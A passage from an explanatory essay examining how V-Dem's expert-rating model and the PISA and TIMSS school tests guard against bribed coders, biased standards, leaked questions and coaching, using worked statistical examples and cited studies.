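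Suppose a country's true level is 0 and a coder's thresholds for the middle answer are −0.5 and 0.5. If the coder's typical error is 1, the probability of the middle answer is F(0.5) − F(−0.5), or 38 percent. If the typical error is 0.5, then β is 2, the γs become −1 and 1, and the probability rises to 68 percent. Suppose a stricter coder with a typical error of 1 has thresholds half a unit higher, at 0 and 1. This coder has a 34 percent chance of choosing the middle answer and the same chance of choosing the one just below it.

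V-Dem has only the coders' answers, so its software estimates every country's z and every coder's β and thresholds together by finding values that make those answers probable. Because the evidence about z comes from the coders themselves, a coder appears accurate, and gets a high β, when his or her ratings rise and fall with those of the others. A coder whose ratings bear no relation to the rest gets a β near zero, which treats the ratings as noise. The model does not allow a negative β, so it ignores a coder who always moves against the others instead of reversing that coder's ratings.

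Once the software has these values, its best estimate for a country and year is a weighted average:

estimate = (m + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (1 + w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here each y is one coder's perception and each w is that coder's weight, which grows with β. The starting value, m, is the average of the coders' raw ratings, adjusted to the model's scale and weighted by their stated confidence. It gets about as much weight as one typical coder.

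Coders gain weight by agreeing with the others when conditions change. Repeating the same number every year is not enough to earn a high weight. If no coder changes a rating for 30 years, the model treats those years as a single observation. Otherwise, long periods without change would make every coder look extremely reliable.

### One bribed coder, then three

Suppose the true answer for a country is 1 on the scale from 0 to 4, and all five of its coders report 1. The government then pays one of them to report 4. The example uses invented weights and, to keep the arithmetic simple, assumes that all five coders have the same thresholds and equal confidence, that each rating equals the perception behind it, and that one step on the answer scale is one unit in the model.

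| Case | Ratings | Weights | Plain average | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 each | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One bribed, with an erratic record | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 0.25 for the bribed coder, 1 for the rest | 1.6 | 1.26 |
| One bribed, with a good record | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1 each | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Three collude for one year | 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 1 each | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Three collude for many years | 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 0.25 for each honest coder, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 3.4 |

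In the second row, the bribed coder's ratings have long failed to track the others', so the model has already cut that coder's weight. The estimate is (1.6 + 4 + 0.25 × 4) / 5.25, or 1.26, and the bribe raises it by less than half as much as it would under a plain average. If the bribed coder states 100 percent confidence and the others state 60, the estimate rises only to 1.31.

A government would do better to bribe a coder with a good record. One false rating after years of honest ones barely reduces that coder's weight, and the model then does no better than the plain average. The median of the five ratings would still be 1, but a median moves in whole steps and doesn't correct for strict or lenient coders or give more weight to accurate ones.

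With three colluding coders, the model can do worse than the plain average. Suppose they report steady progress over ten years in which nothing improved, while the two honest coders report no change. Most of the ratings now show progress, so the estimated z rises and the honest coders appear to have missed real progress. The model gives their ratings less weight, and the estimate climbs to 3.4. By the same formula, there would be a 68 percent chance that the true value lay between about 2.9 and 3.9, a range barely wider than with five honest coders. V-Dem's published ranges would be wider because they also reflect doubt about the weights and thresholds, but nothing in the calculation would indicate that the true value was still 1.

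This happens because the model treats the coders' errors as independent. If an honest coder has a one in ten chance of wrongly answering 4, the chance that three do so independently is one in a thousand, so the model counts three matching answers as strong evidence. But if a minister told all three to answer 4, their answers are not independent, and their agreement is no evidence that 4 is correct. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model "largely assumes away" systematic bias beyond differences in thresholds. Outside information, such as coders' ratings of other countries or of invented cases, does not solve this, because a corrupt coder can rate those honestly and keep a high weight.

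V-Dem protects against collusion mainly by keeping its coders' names secret. If a government bribed 15 of a country's 150 plausible experts at random, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of controlling at least three of the five coders on a given survey. If the country had only ten plausible experts, bribing six would give the government a 74 percent chance. V-Dem also has the most difficulty meeting its target of five coders in small and little-studied countries, where it sometimes asks one person to complete every survey.

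Capturing one survey would raise only part of a country's score. The electoral democracy index draws on 23 expert questions about elections, civil society, the media and other subjects, and different people answer many of them. But a government could frighten a whole profession without knowing any coder's name, for instance by prosecuting academics who criticise it. The resulting errors would all be in the same direction.

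### Screening and simulations

V-Dem checks for suspicious coders after every annual update. An algorithm it introduced in 2023 compares each coder's new ratings with those predicted from the coder's past behaviour and the other coders' ratings. Staff also look for coders who give the same answer throughout while others report changes, who repeat a sequence of numbers, or whose ratings suddenly jump on many questions at once.

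Between 1,200 and 1,700 coders take part in each update. Coppedge and colleagues report that each check for large shifts in ratings leads staff to examine less than 1 percent of coders, or at most about 17 people. Staff strongly presume that the coder is right and ask whether a coup, an election or some other event could explain the ratings. They reassess the coder against the recruitment criteria only if they find no explanation. Over ten years, V-Dem has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen of about 5,000 people.

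That number could be low because few coders cheat or because the checks catch few of those who do. A coder who raises one answer by one step would probably escape notice. The checks also share the model's weakness of comparing coders with one another, so if three of five colluded, the two honest ones would look more unusual. But V-Dem has a good reason to remove ratings sparingly, because staff who could easily discard ratings they disliked would regain the discretion that Doing Business managers abused. V-Dem also keeps the removed ratings in its archive.

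V-Dem publishes individual ratings under anonymous codes, so outsiders can run their own checks. But a corrupt coder could agree on an unusual pattern of answers with a government beforehand, and the government could then use the published data to confirm that the coder had given those answers.

Kyle Marquardt and Daniel Pemstein, two of the model's developers, have tested it on simulated data for which they knew the true values. Pemstein and colleagues summarise the results. A 2018 study found that plain averages can be inaccurate when coders differ in strictness and reliability, and that V-Dem's kind of model often does far better. A 2023 study compared it with other ways of combining ratings under several assumptions about how coders behave, and found that it tended to do as well or better. These results are good evidence that the model handles honest disagreement, but they do not show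 that it can withstand coordinated lying, which is a different kind of error.

### Are the experts too pessimistic?

Coders can also err in the same direction without colluding. V-Dem's data show a decline in democracy over the past decade, particularly in some large countries. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked instead at indicators that need little judgement, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline. They suggested that alarming news coverage may have made experts harsher, or that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that such indicators miss. They could not rule out the second explanation but thought the existing evidence did not justify it.

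The second explanation effectively describes gaming, since a leader who wants to look democratic can leave the ballot boxes alone and put pressure on newspaper owners instead. Observable indicators can miss this kind of evasion, and a shared mood among experts can skew their ratings, so each measure can serve as a check on the other.

Replying for V-Dem in 2024, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues argued in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that many of Little and Meng's indicators were too crude to register a gradual decline. On one seven-point scale of competition for parliament, the five lowest grades all describe parliaments in which the opposition holds no seats. A government could therefore do a lot of damage before its grade fell. Governments can also adapt to an observable test. Researchers have looked for electoral fraud by checking whether certain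 digits appear too often in the official results, but officials who read about the method can randomise the digits they invent.

They also tested V-Dem's data for signs of growing pessimism among its experts, which should lower ratings nearly everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, the electoral democracy index clearly fell in 32 countries and clearly rose in 11, with no clear change in more than 100. Indicators of censorship and the repression of civil society fell more often than indicators of vote buying. This counts against a uniform bias, but not against one that is strongest in countries with the most alarming coverage.

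Coders may revise their old ratings, so another test checked whether they had lowered them, as some should have if they had grown more pessimistic. Fewer than 1.4 percent changed any score from 2019 onwards on the questions in the index, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism. This is weak evidence, though, because a coder who becomes stricter but leaves the old ratings alone will also create a false decline, which is the pattern Little and Meng were worried about. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all of a country's coders became stricter in the same years, the model probably could not correct for it.

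V-Dem might also have recruited unusually gloomy people. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions they designed with Little and Meng. They asked political scientists at American universities to rate democracy in the United States and 12 other countries. Those V-Dem had invited to code gave higher average ratings than the rest for 12 of the 13 countries, and those willing to code gave higher average ratings for all 13, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. V-Dem had invited only 60 of the 544 respondents. The results make it unlikely that V-Dem selects pessimists, but they cannot show whether political scientists as a group have become gloomier.

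Little and Meng welcomed these tests in their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, but said that none directly examined a bias that changes over time. They also asked why, if leaders have weakened people's rights, those leaders are not staying in power longer. Voters may be punishing them, or the damage may be smaller than experts believe.

The two sides disagree less about the size of the decline than readers of their debate might expect. Averaged across countries, V-Dem's index fell modestly, while Little and Meng's was mostly flat, with an even smaller drop at the end. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) used observable indicators to predict the scores of three democracy indices. They found a decline that began later and was weaker than in some of the original indices, and was at most modest on average.

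### An experiment on 334 coders

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test so far. Most of the researchers belong to V-Dem, but they registered their main analyses in advance, and Little advised them on which questions were vague enough to be most at risk. In 2024 they added a short survey to V-Dem's coding task, and 334 coders, about a fifth of those active, completed it. Of them, 88 percent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Coders who were gloomier about the world tended to be gloomier about their own country.

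To test whether coders' views of global democracy affect how they judge their own country, the researchers randomized the order of the questions. About half the coders had to think about global democracy before judging the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial increase), this group averaged 0.31 and the other group 0.35. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02.

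The coders also judged whether restaurants in their country had got better or worse. The group that had first thought about global democracy was significantly gloomier, at 0.63 against 0.71. The experiment does not show that the reminder affected judgements of democracy any less than judgements of restaurants, because the ranges for the two effects overlap heavily. Marquardt and colleagues are therefore too generous when they take the result as a sign that experts can keep their own subject separate from their general mood. The reminder was also mild. Nearly all of these coders already believed democracy was in decline, and a question that briefly brings that belief to mind cannot reproduce the effect of years of reading about it.

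The researchers then compared coders' opinions with the changes in their ratings between 2012 and 2023, measured on a scale from −1 (the largest possible fall) to 1 (the largest possible rise). For the questions in V-Dem's liberal democracy index, coders' opinions about their own country (a coefficient of 0.16) predicted these changes better than their opinions about the world (0.09). The researchers conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most.

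An effect of this size is small on the full scale but not compared with the decline in question. On the global question, where 0.5 means no change, the coders averaged 0.18. If the whole correlation were causal and they had all answered 0.5, the average change in their ratings would have been higher by 0.09 × 0.32, or about 0.03. The average change they recorded was −0.03, so pessimism could in principle account for the entire average decline in this sample. Nothing shows that it does, since coders who see their own country getting worse may assume that the rest of the world is too. Pessimism also could not explain steep falls in particular countries, which are many times larger. The expert data are therefore much better evidence of democratic collapse in a given country than of a slight decline across the world.

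### Nationals and foreigners

V-Dem has looked for other traits that might bias its coders, including age, sex, education and views about democracy. Coppedge and colleagues report that only country of origin is consistently associated with ratings, and that domestic experts rate more harshly. Using V-Dem's own data, Bush and Platas (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*. They compared nationals with non-nationals among almost 2,300 coders on 71 questions, allowing for differences between countries and years.

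| Nationals' ratings compared with non-nationals' | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More favourable | 43 | 60% |
| Less favourable | 14 | 20% |
| No significant difference | 14 | 20% |

Nationals were more favourable than outsiders on 11 of the 12 questions about elections. When coders gave the country they coded a single mark out of 100 for democracy, nationals' marks were about 7 points higher, but the gap disappeared once Bush and Platas compared coders of the same country. Much of the original gap therefore reflected which countries nationals had rated. Nationals of rich countries were more generous than outsiders, while nationals of poor countries were slightly harsher.

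Bush and Platas also surveyed 118 experts on Uganda, using Freedom House's questions. Ugandan experts scored the country about 11 points higher on a 100-point scale than foreign experts did. The Ugandans followed more local news, and the two groups also disagreed about how free some invented countries were, so they may have had different ideas of what counts as free. The gap therefore does not show that either group was wrong.

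The two accounts of V-Dem's coders may differ because they used different samples. For example, Bush and Platas left out coders who had rated several countries because they could not determine those coders' nationality. But their article gives results for each group of questions, while V-Dem's methodology document states its finding in one sentence, without figures. On the published evidence, V-Dem's claim that domestic experts are harsher does not hold as a general rule.

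A steady difference between nationals' and foreigners' ratings distorts trends less than a change in the mix of coders. Suppose nationals rate a country half a step higher than foreigners do, and a panel of three nationals and two foreigners becomes a panel of five nationals. The plain average then rises by 0.2 of a step although nothing in the country has changed. V-Dem's personal thresholds should remove much of that jump if the new coders also rate earlier years that the departing coders rated. Without that overlap, the model has little evidence to distinguish a more lenient panel from a freer country.

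## Making experts in different countries use one scale

V-Dem can use its model to distinguish a lenient expert from a strict one if both have rated the same country in the same years. But most experts rate only one country, so experts on different countries have seldom rated the same country. If all the experts on one country are lenient, its score may be too high even though nobody has tried to influence it.

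### When "somewhat" means "mostly"

Differential item functioning means that people use the same answer scale in different ways. Pemstein and colleagues give the example of two coders, Mary and Bob, where Mary's "somewhat" may be Bob's "mostly". On V-Dem's question about political killings, a 2 ("somewhat" free of them) covers occasional killings that top leaders typically do not approve, and a 3 ("mostly" free) covers a few isolated cases. Suppose the police murder three activists in a year without orders from above. Both coders know the same facts and neither makes a mistake, but Mary calls the killings occasional and answers 2, while Bob calls them isolated and answers 3.

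If Mary is a strict coder and Bob a lenient one, and both rate the same country for several decades, Bob's ratings will be consistently higher, and the model can attribute the difference to his lower thresholds. But suppose Mary and four equally strict coders rate one country, while Bob and four equally lenient coders rate another with an identical record. All five coders give Mary's country a 2, and all five give Bob's a 3. The perfect agreement within each group makes the ratings look accurate, even though the countries' scores differ only because one group is stricter.

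Researchers cannot detect this bias from the ratings of Bob's country alone. In V-Dem's model, the probability of each answer depends on the distance between the coder's thresholds and the country's true level. If the true level and all five coders' thresholds were one unit lower, the distances would stay the same, and so would the probabilities. The ratings therefore fit a freer country with average coders exactly as well as a less free country with lenient ones. Adding more years, or more coders with the same standard, would not help. The ratings would still show whether the country had improved, but not how it compared with others.

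Outside facts sometimes expose this kind of bias. *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) cites a comparison of self-rated health in 46 countries that ranked Indonesia, Nepal and Peru among the five healthiest and France and Spain among the bottom five. Objective measures of health contradict that order. Objective measures of press freedom or judicial independence are harder to find.

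The evidence is mixed on whether experts in different countries share a standard, though they might be expected to do so more often than the general public. *Comparative Research Is Harder Than We Thought* tested an expert survey on electoral integrity and found that answers were not comparable across world regions on any of its eleven dimensions, although some individual questions held up in most regions. Leslie, Polk and colleagues (2023) studied experts who placed political parties on an economic left-right scale in Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel and the United States, and found no substantively important systematic bias. Perhaps political scientists everywhere learn similar meanings of "left" and "right" but different ideas of what makes an election fair. An index producer would have to test its own questions to find out whether experts in different countries answer them on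 the same scale.

### Rating invented people

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented case that many people rate on the same scale. Because everyone rates the same case, systematic differences in their ratings should come from how they use the scale. King, Murray and colleagues developed the method for surveys of the public and tried it on a question about political influence (*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, 2004).

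Survey respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, choosing one of five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then rated five invented characters the same way, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. Alison, for instance, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and seems likely to win. In Jane's case, an opposition party has made the same promise, but the government is certain to win. Moses cannot vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

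The 2002 survey covered 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexicans had recently voted out their long-ruling party, while China had only limited local elections. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans did. Adjusting the answers with the vignettes reversed the result. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than Moses's.

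King and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for age, sex and education. Without the vignettes, the Chinese respondents scored 0.67 units above the Mexicans, on a scale where one unit is the standard deviation of otherwise similar people's answers. With the vignettes, they scored 0.36 units below, with a margin of error of about 0.18. The Chinese respondents needed much less influence before they moved from "no say at all" to "little say". The researchers had no direct measure of influence to compare with the corrected figures, so they relied on what was known about the two political systems. The provinces also did not make up a national sample. Still, the reversal shows that differences in standards can be large enough to put two countries in the wrong order.

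The simplest correction needs no statistical model. It replaces a person's own answer with its position among that person's vignette ratings. With three vignettes, the corrected answer is 1 if the person's own answer is below Moses, 2 if it equals Moses, 3 if it lies between Moses and Jane, 4 if it equals Jane, 5 if it lies between Jane and Alison, 6 if it equals Alison, and 7 if it is above Alison. Two invented respondents show how this works:

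| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Own answer | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Respondent B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

A reports having more influence than B does. But A also rates every character more generously, and he places himself below a character named Jane, while B places herself level with Jane. After the correction, B is rated as having more influence.

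When respondents give different characters the same rating, their corrected answer can be ambiguous. If someone gives Moses, Jane and themselves a 2, the corrected answer could be 2, 3 or 4. The method also can't separate people who all rate themselves below the lowest vignette. The 40 percent of Chinese respondents who put themselves below Moses all get a corrected answer of 1, although some of them surely had more influence than others. The statistical version gets more information from ties and inconsistent answers by treating some of them as random error. It can also save money, because only some respondents need to rate the vignettes.

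### Two assumptions that can fail

Response consistency is the assumption that people rate the vignettes by the same standard they use for themselves. If respondents say Alison has "a lot of say" but would need more influence than she has before saying the same about themselves, their vignette ratings will give the wrong correction.

Vignette equivalence is the assumption that everyone sees the same underlying level in a vignette, apart from random error, even if they use different words for it. This assumption can easily fail. King and colleagues considered describing a very healthy person as able to run 20 kilometres, but in interviews, some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill. They would have rated that person as less healthy than someone who could run only five kilometres.

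Response consistency has failed in practice. Surveys usually ask people to imagine that the characters are their own age. Grol-Prokopczyk describes an earlier study of hers in which older people in Wisconsin rated invented characters' health more harshly than younger people did. The correction therefore raised the older people's ratings of their own health, and the corrected figures implied that health does not get worse with age. The most likely explanation is that older respondents ignored the instruction and judged the characters as younger people. She also cites a study of work disability in Europe that had a similar result. Its researchers formally tested response consistency and concluded that it did not hold. When they dropped the assumption, the effect of age went in the expected direction.

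In her 2014 experiment with 1,765 Americans, she emphasized the characters' ages, either by introducing the characters as "people your age" or by stating each one's age. Both versions seemed to work better than the earlier wording. But she had no objective measure of health to compare with, so she judged success by whether the implausible age pattern disappeared.

The vignette method is generally hard to test. Researchers can check response consistency properly only when they have an objective measure, and then they hardly need the vignettes. The usual test of vignette equivalence is whether people put the characters in the same order. This test is weak because people in two countries could agree on the order and still see different levels in every vignette.

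PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, included vignettes about invented mathematics teachers in its 2012 pupil questionnaire to correct what pupils said about their own teachers. A pupil who reads poorly or carelessly may rate a helpful teacher in the vignettes the same as an unhelpful one, or lower, so the corrected answers partly reflect reading skill. Pupils who read well also tend to do well in mathematics, so the correction could have failed even if the corrected answers match test results better than the raw answers do.

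Experts on a country are less likely to misread a vignette, but they may still apply a different standard to their own country. An expert might excuse some police violence because the country has just come out of a civil war, and judge the same violence more severely in an invented country with no history. V-Dem (2018) deliberately leaves context out of its vignettes so that a rating shows only how the expert understands the scale. That makes the vignettes easier to compare with each other, but rating them is less like rating a real country.

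### How V-Dem links its coders

V-Dem connects experts on different countries in three ways. First, bridge coders rate at least one additional country over a long period, usually from 1900 or 2005 to the present. Coppedge and colleagues' 2026 methodology puts the number of bridge coders at about 600 in one part and about 700 in another. The lower figure is about 12 percent of all coders. Bridge coders rate 2.5 countries each on average. Second, another 350 or so experts, called lateral coders, rated several countries for a short period, usually a single date in 2012. They covered 5.5 countries each on average, and a few covered as many as 14.

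Suppose Bob rates both his own country and Mary's at 3, while Mary and her colleagues rate hers at 2. If Bob knows Mary's country well, the most likely explanation is that his standard is about one step more lenient than theirs. The 3 he gave his own country then means about the same as a 2 from Mary. The model also assumes that experts on the same country have similar thresholds, so Bob's ratings affect the estimates of his colleagues' thresholds, even if those colleagues have never rated another country.

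Few experts know two countries well enough to rate both, but any expert can rate an invented one. In its 2015–16 update, V-Dem introduced vignettes, each of which describes a country and year without naming either. It gave 116 vignettes for 31 questions to 599 experts on 94 countries. The next round had 224 vignettes for 66 questions and 1,400 experts, and later updates covered essentially every question that experts answer. V-Dem's researchers try to place each vignette near the boundary between two answers, where strict and lenient coders are most likely to disagree. After each update, they look for vignettes that coders rank inconsistently and write new ones. In 2018 they replaced about a fifth of the vignettes, choosing those that had worked worst.

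The vignettes are optional. Coders who do them usually get vignettes for a random fifth of the questions in their surveys. According to Pemstein and colleagues, the response rate among returning coders has often been close to 80 percent.

The model treats a vignette, or invented case, much like any other country and year, except that experts from all over the world have rated it. If experts on one country consistently rate the vignettes higher than other experts do, the model lowers its estimates of their thresholds and therefore of their country's score. Since 2020, V-Dem has used lateral ratings in the same way, to help estimate experts' thresholds but not to score countries directly. When lateral ratings did count directly, a country's score could jump for the one year that outsiders had rated and then fall back.

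V-Dem has found differences in standards between generations of coders as well as between countries. Experts on the period before 1900 also rated 1900 to 1920, and many of them scored those years higher than experts on the modern period did. Most countries were less democratic in the nineteenth century, so the historical experts were probably comparing those years with something worse. Coders who joined after the first wave initially rated only the years since 2005, and may have judged them against recent decades instead of the whole century. V-Dem now asks new coders to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, and their scores have moved closer to those of the original coders.

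### Where the links are too thin

Coppedge and colleagues say that even this much bridge coding does not fully solve the problem of comparing countries. V-Dem therefore also relies on treating a run of years as one observation when no coder changes a rating. A century of ratings by local experts may then shrink to a dozen observations, so the ratings that connect the country to others carry more weight.

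Before V-Dem began using vignettes, Pemstein, Tzelgov and Wang had studied the shortage of links (*Evaluating and Improving Item Response Theory Models for Cross-National Expert Surveys*, 2015). They used simulations to examine how many links the model needs when standards differ between countries and when some countries hardly change over time. Countries that hardly change are difficult because their experts may use only one or two of the five answers, which gives the model little information about those experts' other thresholds. They also developed search algorithms to choose which additional countries coders should rate. V-Dem used to encourage coders to pick countries with very different histories from their own, but it now asks them to rate countries that have few bridge coders.

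*Bridging the Grade Gap*, a paper on university classes with several graders, found that having graders mark some of the same work could cut bias by more than half while adding less than 10 percent to their workload. Such overlap is harder to arrange among country experts, because very few experts on Laos can also rate Peru, whereas any grader in a course can mark any student's paper.

When a country has few links to others, V-Dem's model uses its coders' raw ratings, in effect assuming that they apply the same standard as everyone else. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model will not correct for differences in coders' standards (differential item functioning) in those cases. They chose this approach because the usual alternative pulled poorly connected countries towards the world average, including northern European countries that had received perfect ratings for decades. The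 choice is sensible for Denmark, but it also lets a poorly connected country with lenient experts keep its inflated score. Depending on the question, between one and three countries had no connection to the rest.

### Lenient standards and dishonest ratings

Vignettes offer some protection against a government that has lowered its citizens' expectations. If journalists have been prosecuted for so long that local experts regard a few trials a year as normal, the experts may sincerely rate the country's press freedom highly. They will probably be just as generous to an invented country with a few trials a year, and the model can then correct for their generosity. Without that correction, the repression would inflate the country's score, even if the government never meant to influence an index.

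Vignettes do not protect against coders who rate the invented cases honestly and exaggerate only for the real country, because the correction subtracts only the amount by which they overrated the invented cases. In the table below, the real country and the invented one both deserve a 2, and all of the real country's coders behave alike.

| The country's coders | Invented case | Own country | Corrected score |
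|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with an average standard | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest, with a lenient standard | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Exaggerate only for their own country | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Also underrate the invented case | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the third row, the coders rate the vignettes honestly, so their standard looks average and their exaggeration goes uncorrected. In the last row, they mark the invented country down, which makes them appear strict, so the correction raises their own country's score even further. V-Dem's model would add less than a full point, because it assumes that standards differ only moderately. A single coder who tried this would also look out of line with the others from the same country. But the method doesn't prevent it, and coders can easily tell an invented country from their own.

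The weakness comes from the assumption of response consistency, because V-Dem's model gives each coder the same set of thresholds for all countries. Pemstein and colleagues note that a coder may use different thresholds for different countries, and they are considering ways to handle this. However, if the model allowed coders a completely separate standard for their own country, their ratings of invented countries could not be used to estimate that standard, and the original problem would return.

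Outside experts are a better check on this kind of exaggeration. Suppose a country's own experts rate it 3, several foreign bridge coders rate it 2, and both groups give the vignettes the same ratings. A general difference in standards would then be unlikely to explain the gap. The local experts might be under pressure or loyal to the government, or they might know about improvements that the foreigners missed. V-Dem would have to look at the evidence behind the ratings to find out which.

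## Secret questions, rotated booklets and sampling rules in PISA and TIMSS

International school tests depend less on expert judgement than democracy indices do, because most of their questions have a right answer. A government can still game them by teaching pupils the questions in advance, or by keeping weak pupils away from the test. Secrecy and test design make it harder to teach the questions, and sampling rules make it harder to exclude weak pupils.

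The best-known test is PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run it since 2000. PISA asks 15-year-olds to apply reading, maths and science to unfamiliar problems. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, more than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test. The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement runs TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study. TIMSS has tested fourth- and eighth-grade pupils every four years since 1995 and follows what schools teach more closely than PISA does. Both tests use a scale that originally had an average of 500, with about two-thirds of pupils scoring between 400 and 600.

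### Keeping the questions secret

A secure item is a test question that the producer keeps secret so it can be reused. PISA tests different pupils in each round, so a higher score could mean that pupils know more or that the new questions were easier. Repeating some questions distinguishes between these explanations. *Methodology and Technical Notes*, from the American government's education statistics agency (NCES), lists 234 maths questions in the 2022 test, 74 of them from earlier rounds. All 197 reading and 115 science questions came from earlier rounds.

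Under the OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025), only approved project staff and the pupils sitting the test may see the questions. After each round the OECD releases a few of them so that outsiders can judge what PISA measures. The OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026), for instance, prints one about an offshore wind farm. Anyone can practise a released question, so the OECD has to write a replacement and try it out on pupils in many countries.

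Secrecy works better against schools than against governments. Each participating country sets up a National Centre, whose staff translate the questions well before the test. They are bound by confidentiality agreements, but they can see the whole test. A determined ministry could also interview pupils afterwards and use what they remember to reconstruct the questions that PISA will use again. In a country that tests the usual minimum of 6,300 pupils, about 780 would see each maths question. Secrecy therefore needs support from a design that makes a stolen question of little use.

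### Ten hours of questions in a 90-minute test

To rotate booklets, the producer divides a large pool of questions into blocks, combines the blocks into many different booklets, and gives each pupil one booklet at random. In 2015, the eighth-grade TIMSS pool had 28 blocks of about 22 minutes each, or more than ten hours of questions. TIMSS arranged the blocks in 14 booklets of four each, so each pupil worked for 90 minutes. Every block appeared in two booklets, which linked the booklets to one another.

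PISA now does something similar on computers. Answering all 234 maths questions in the 2022 test would have taken more than six hours. Each pupil spent about an hour on maths, answering 28 to 30 questions, and another hour on other subjects. PISA divided the maths questions into three sets of 78 and rotated them among three randomly chosen groups of pupils. One such rotation would be:

| Group | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
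|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
| B | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 1 |
| C | Set 3 | Set 1 | Set 2 |

At each stage a pupil received only 9 or 10 questions from the set. The first batch was of medium difficulty. After that, the computer usually chose a harder or easier batch based on the pupil's earlier answers, but it gave some pupils batches regardless of those answers.

Because pupils answer different questions, the share they get right is not a fair comparison. PISA uses a statistical model related to the one V-Dem uses for its coders. In a simple version, the probability that a pupil answers a question correctly is:

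P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the pupil's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones. If a is 1, a pupil with an ability of 0 has a 73 percent chance of getting an easy question (b = −1) right and a 27 percent chance of getting a hard one (b = 1) right. The model therefore gives the same estimated ability to a group that gets 73 percent of the easy questions right and a group that gets 27 percent of the hard ones right.

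Thirty answers give little information about one pupil, and PISA does not try to give pupils individual marks. The model uses each pupil's answers and background information to produce a range of plausible abilities. PISA draws ten values from that range, calculates the country's average with each set of draws, and averages the ten results. Errors in the estimates for individual pupils mostly cancel out across thousands of pupils.

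### What a leaked question is worth

Suppose a ministry obtains ten of the 234 maths questions and drills every pupil until they all get those ten right. Half of the pupils would have got them right anyway. If k questions leak from a pool of N and a share p of pupils already knew the answers, the share of correct answers rises by:

gain = (k / N) × (1 − p) = (10 / 234) × 0.5 ≈ 2 percentage points

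On average, a pupil would see only 1.2 of the ten leaked questions. In the simple model above, with one unit of ability equal to 100 points on the PISA scale, the drill would raise the country's score by about 9 points. If every pupil answered the same 29 questions and ten of those had leaked, the share of correct answers would rise by about 17 percentage points and the country's score by about 70 points.

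A leak of ten questions still matters, because nine points can move a country several places in the middle of the table. But to gain 70 points under rotation, the ministry would have to drill pupils on about 80 questions, and pupils who can solve that many varied problems have probably learned some maths.

Drilling can also be detected, because the PISA contractors check whether each question is about as hard in each country as the model predicts. Ten questions that are suddenly very easy in one country will stand out. In 2018 the contractors found an odd pattern in Viet Nam, where pupils did much better on multiple-choice questions than their answers to open questions implied. Some of the oddities had not appeared in the field trial a year earlier, which made culture or curriculum a less likely explanation. No one established the cause, so the case is evidence that the check can find strange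 data, but it does not show that Viet Nam cheated.

A leak of old questions might also show up as a gap between pupils' results on old and new questions. This check was possible in maths in 2022 but not in reading or science, which had no new questions.

### Coaching

The OECD publishes a framework describing the skills that PISA tests and the kinds of problem it uses. A ministry can teach to the framework without seeing any secret questions. A higher score reflects a real improvement if pupils learn to read graphs and weigh evidence and can do so outside the test, but it is gaming if they learn only how the test screens work. Most coaching probably teaches some of both. It may also take time from music or history, which PISA does not test.

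The OECD's standards for PISA are based on the assumption that pupils can revise for the test, although DW, the German broadcaster, describes it as one they cannot revise for. The OECD warns that training pupils for the test "will heavily degrade the consistency and validity of the data". Schools may give pupils general information and sample questions supplied by the OECD, but the OECD considers it inappropriate to give participating pupils formal training, including practice tests and drills, to raise scores.

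The rule applies to pupils taking part. National Centres normally collect the pupil lists they sample from no more than eight weeks before testing, so a ministry has little time to coach only the chosen pupils. It can avoid the rule by coaching all pupils earlier. An education official in the Philippine capital region said that schools there had written PISA-like questions and "are trying to train our students to answer these questions", according to the Philippine News Agency's *DepEd*. Teachers were also urged to work PISA into daily lessons.

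Ministries usually know which schools have been chosen long before they know which pupils have. The Star's *Students being prepped for Pisa assessment* (February 2015) reported that Malaysia had given PISA-style exercises to pupils in that year's assessment and trained their teachers. Malaysia had 230 schools in the assessment and planned to test 42 pupils in each. The ministry announced the preparation openly and described it as a way to familiarise pupils with the test, so it does not seem to have regarded it as cheating. The 2025 standards discourage this kind of preparation.

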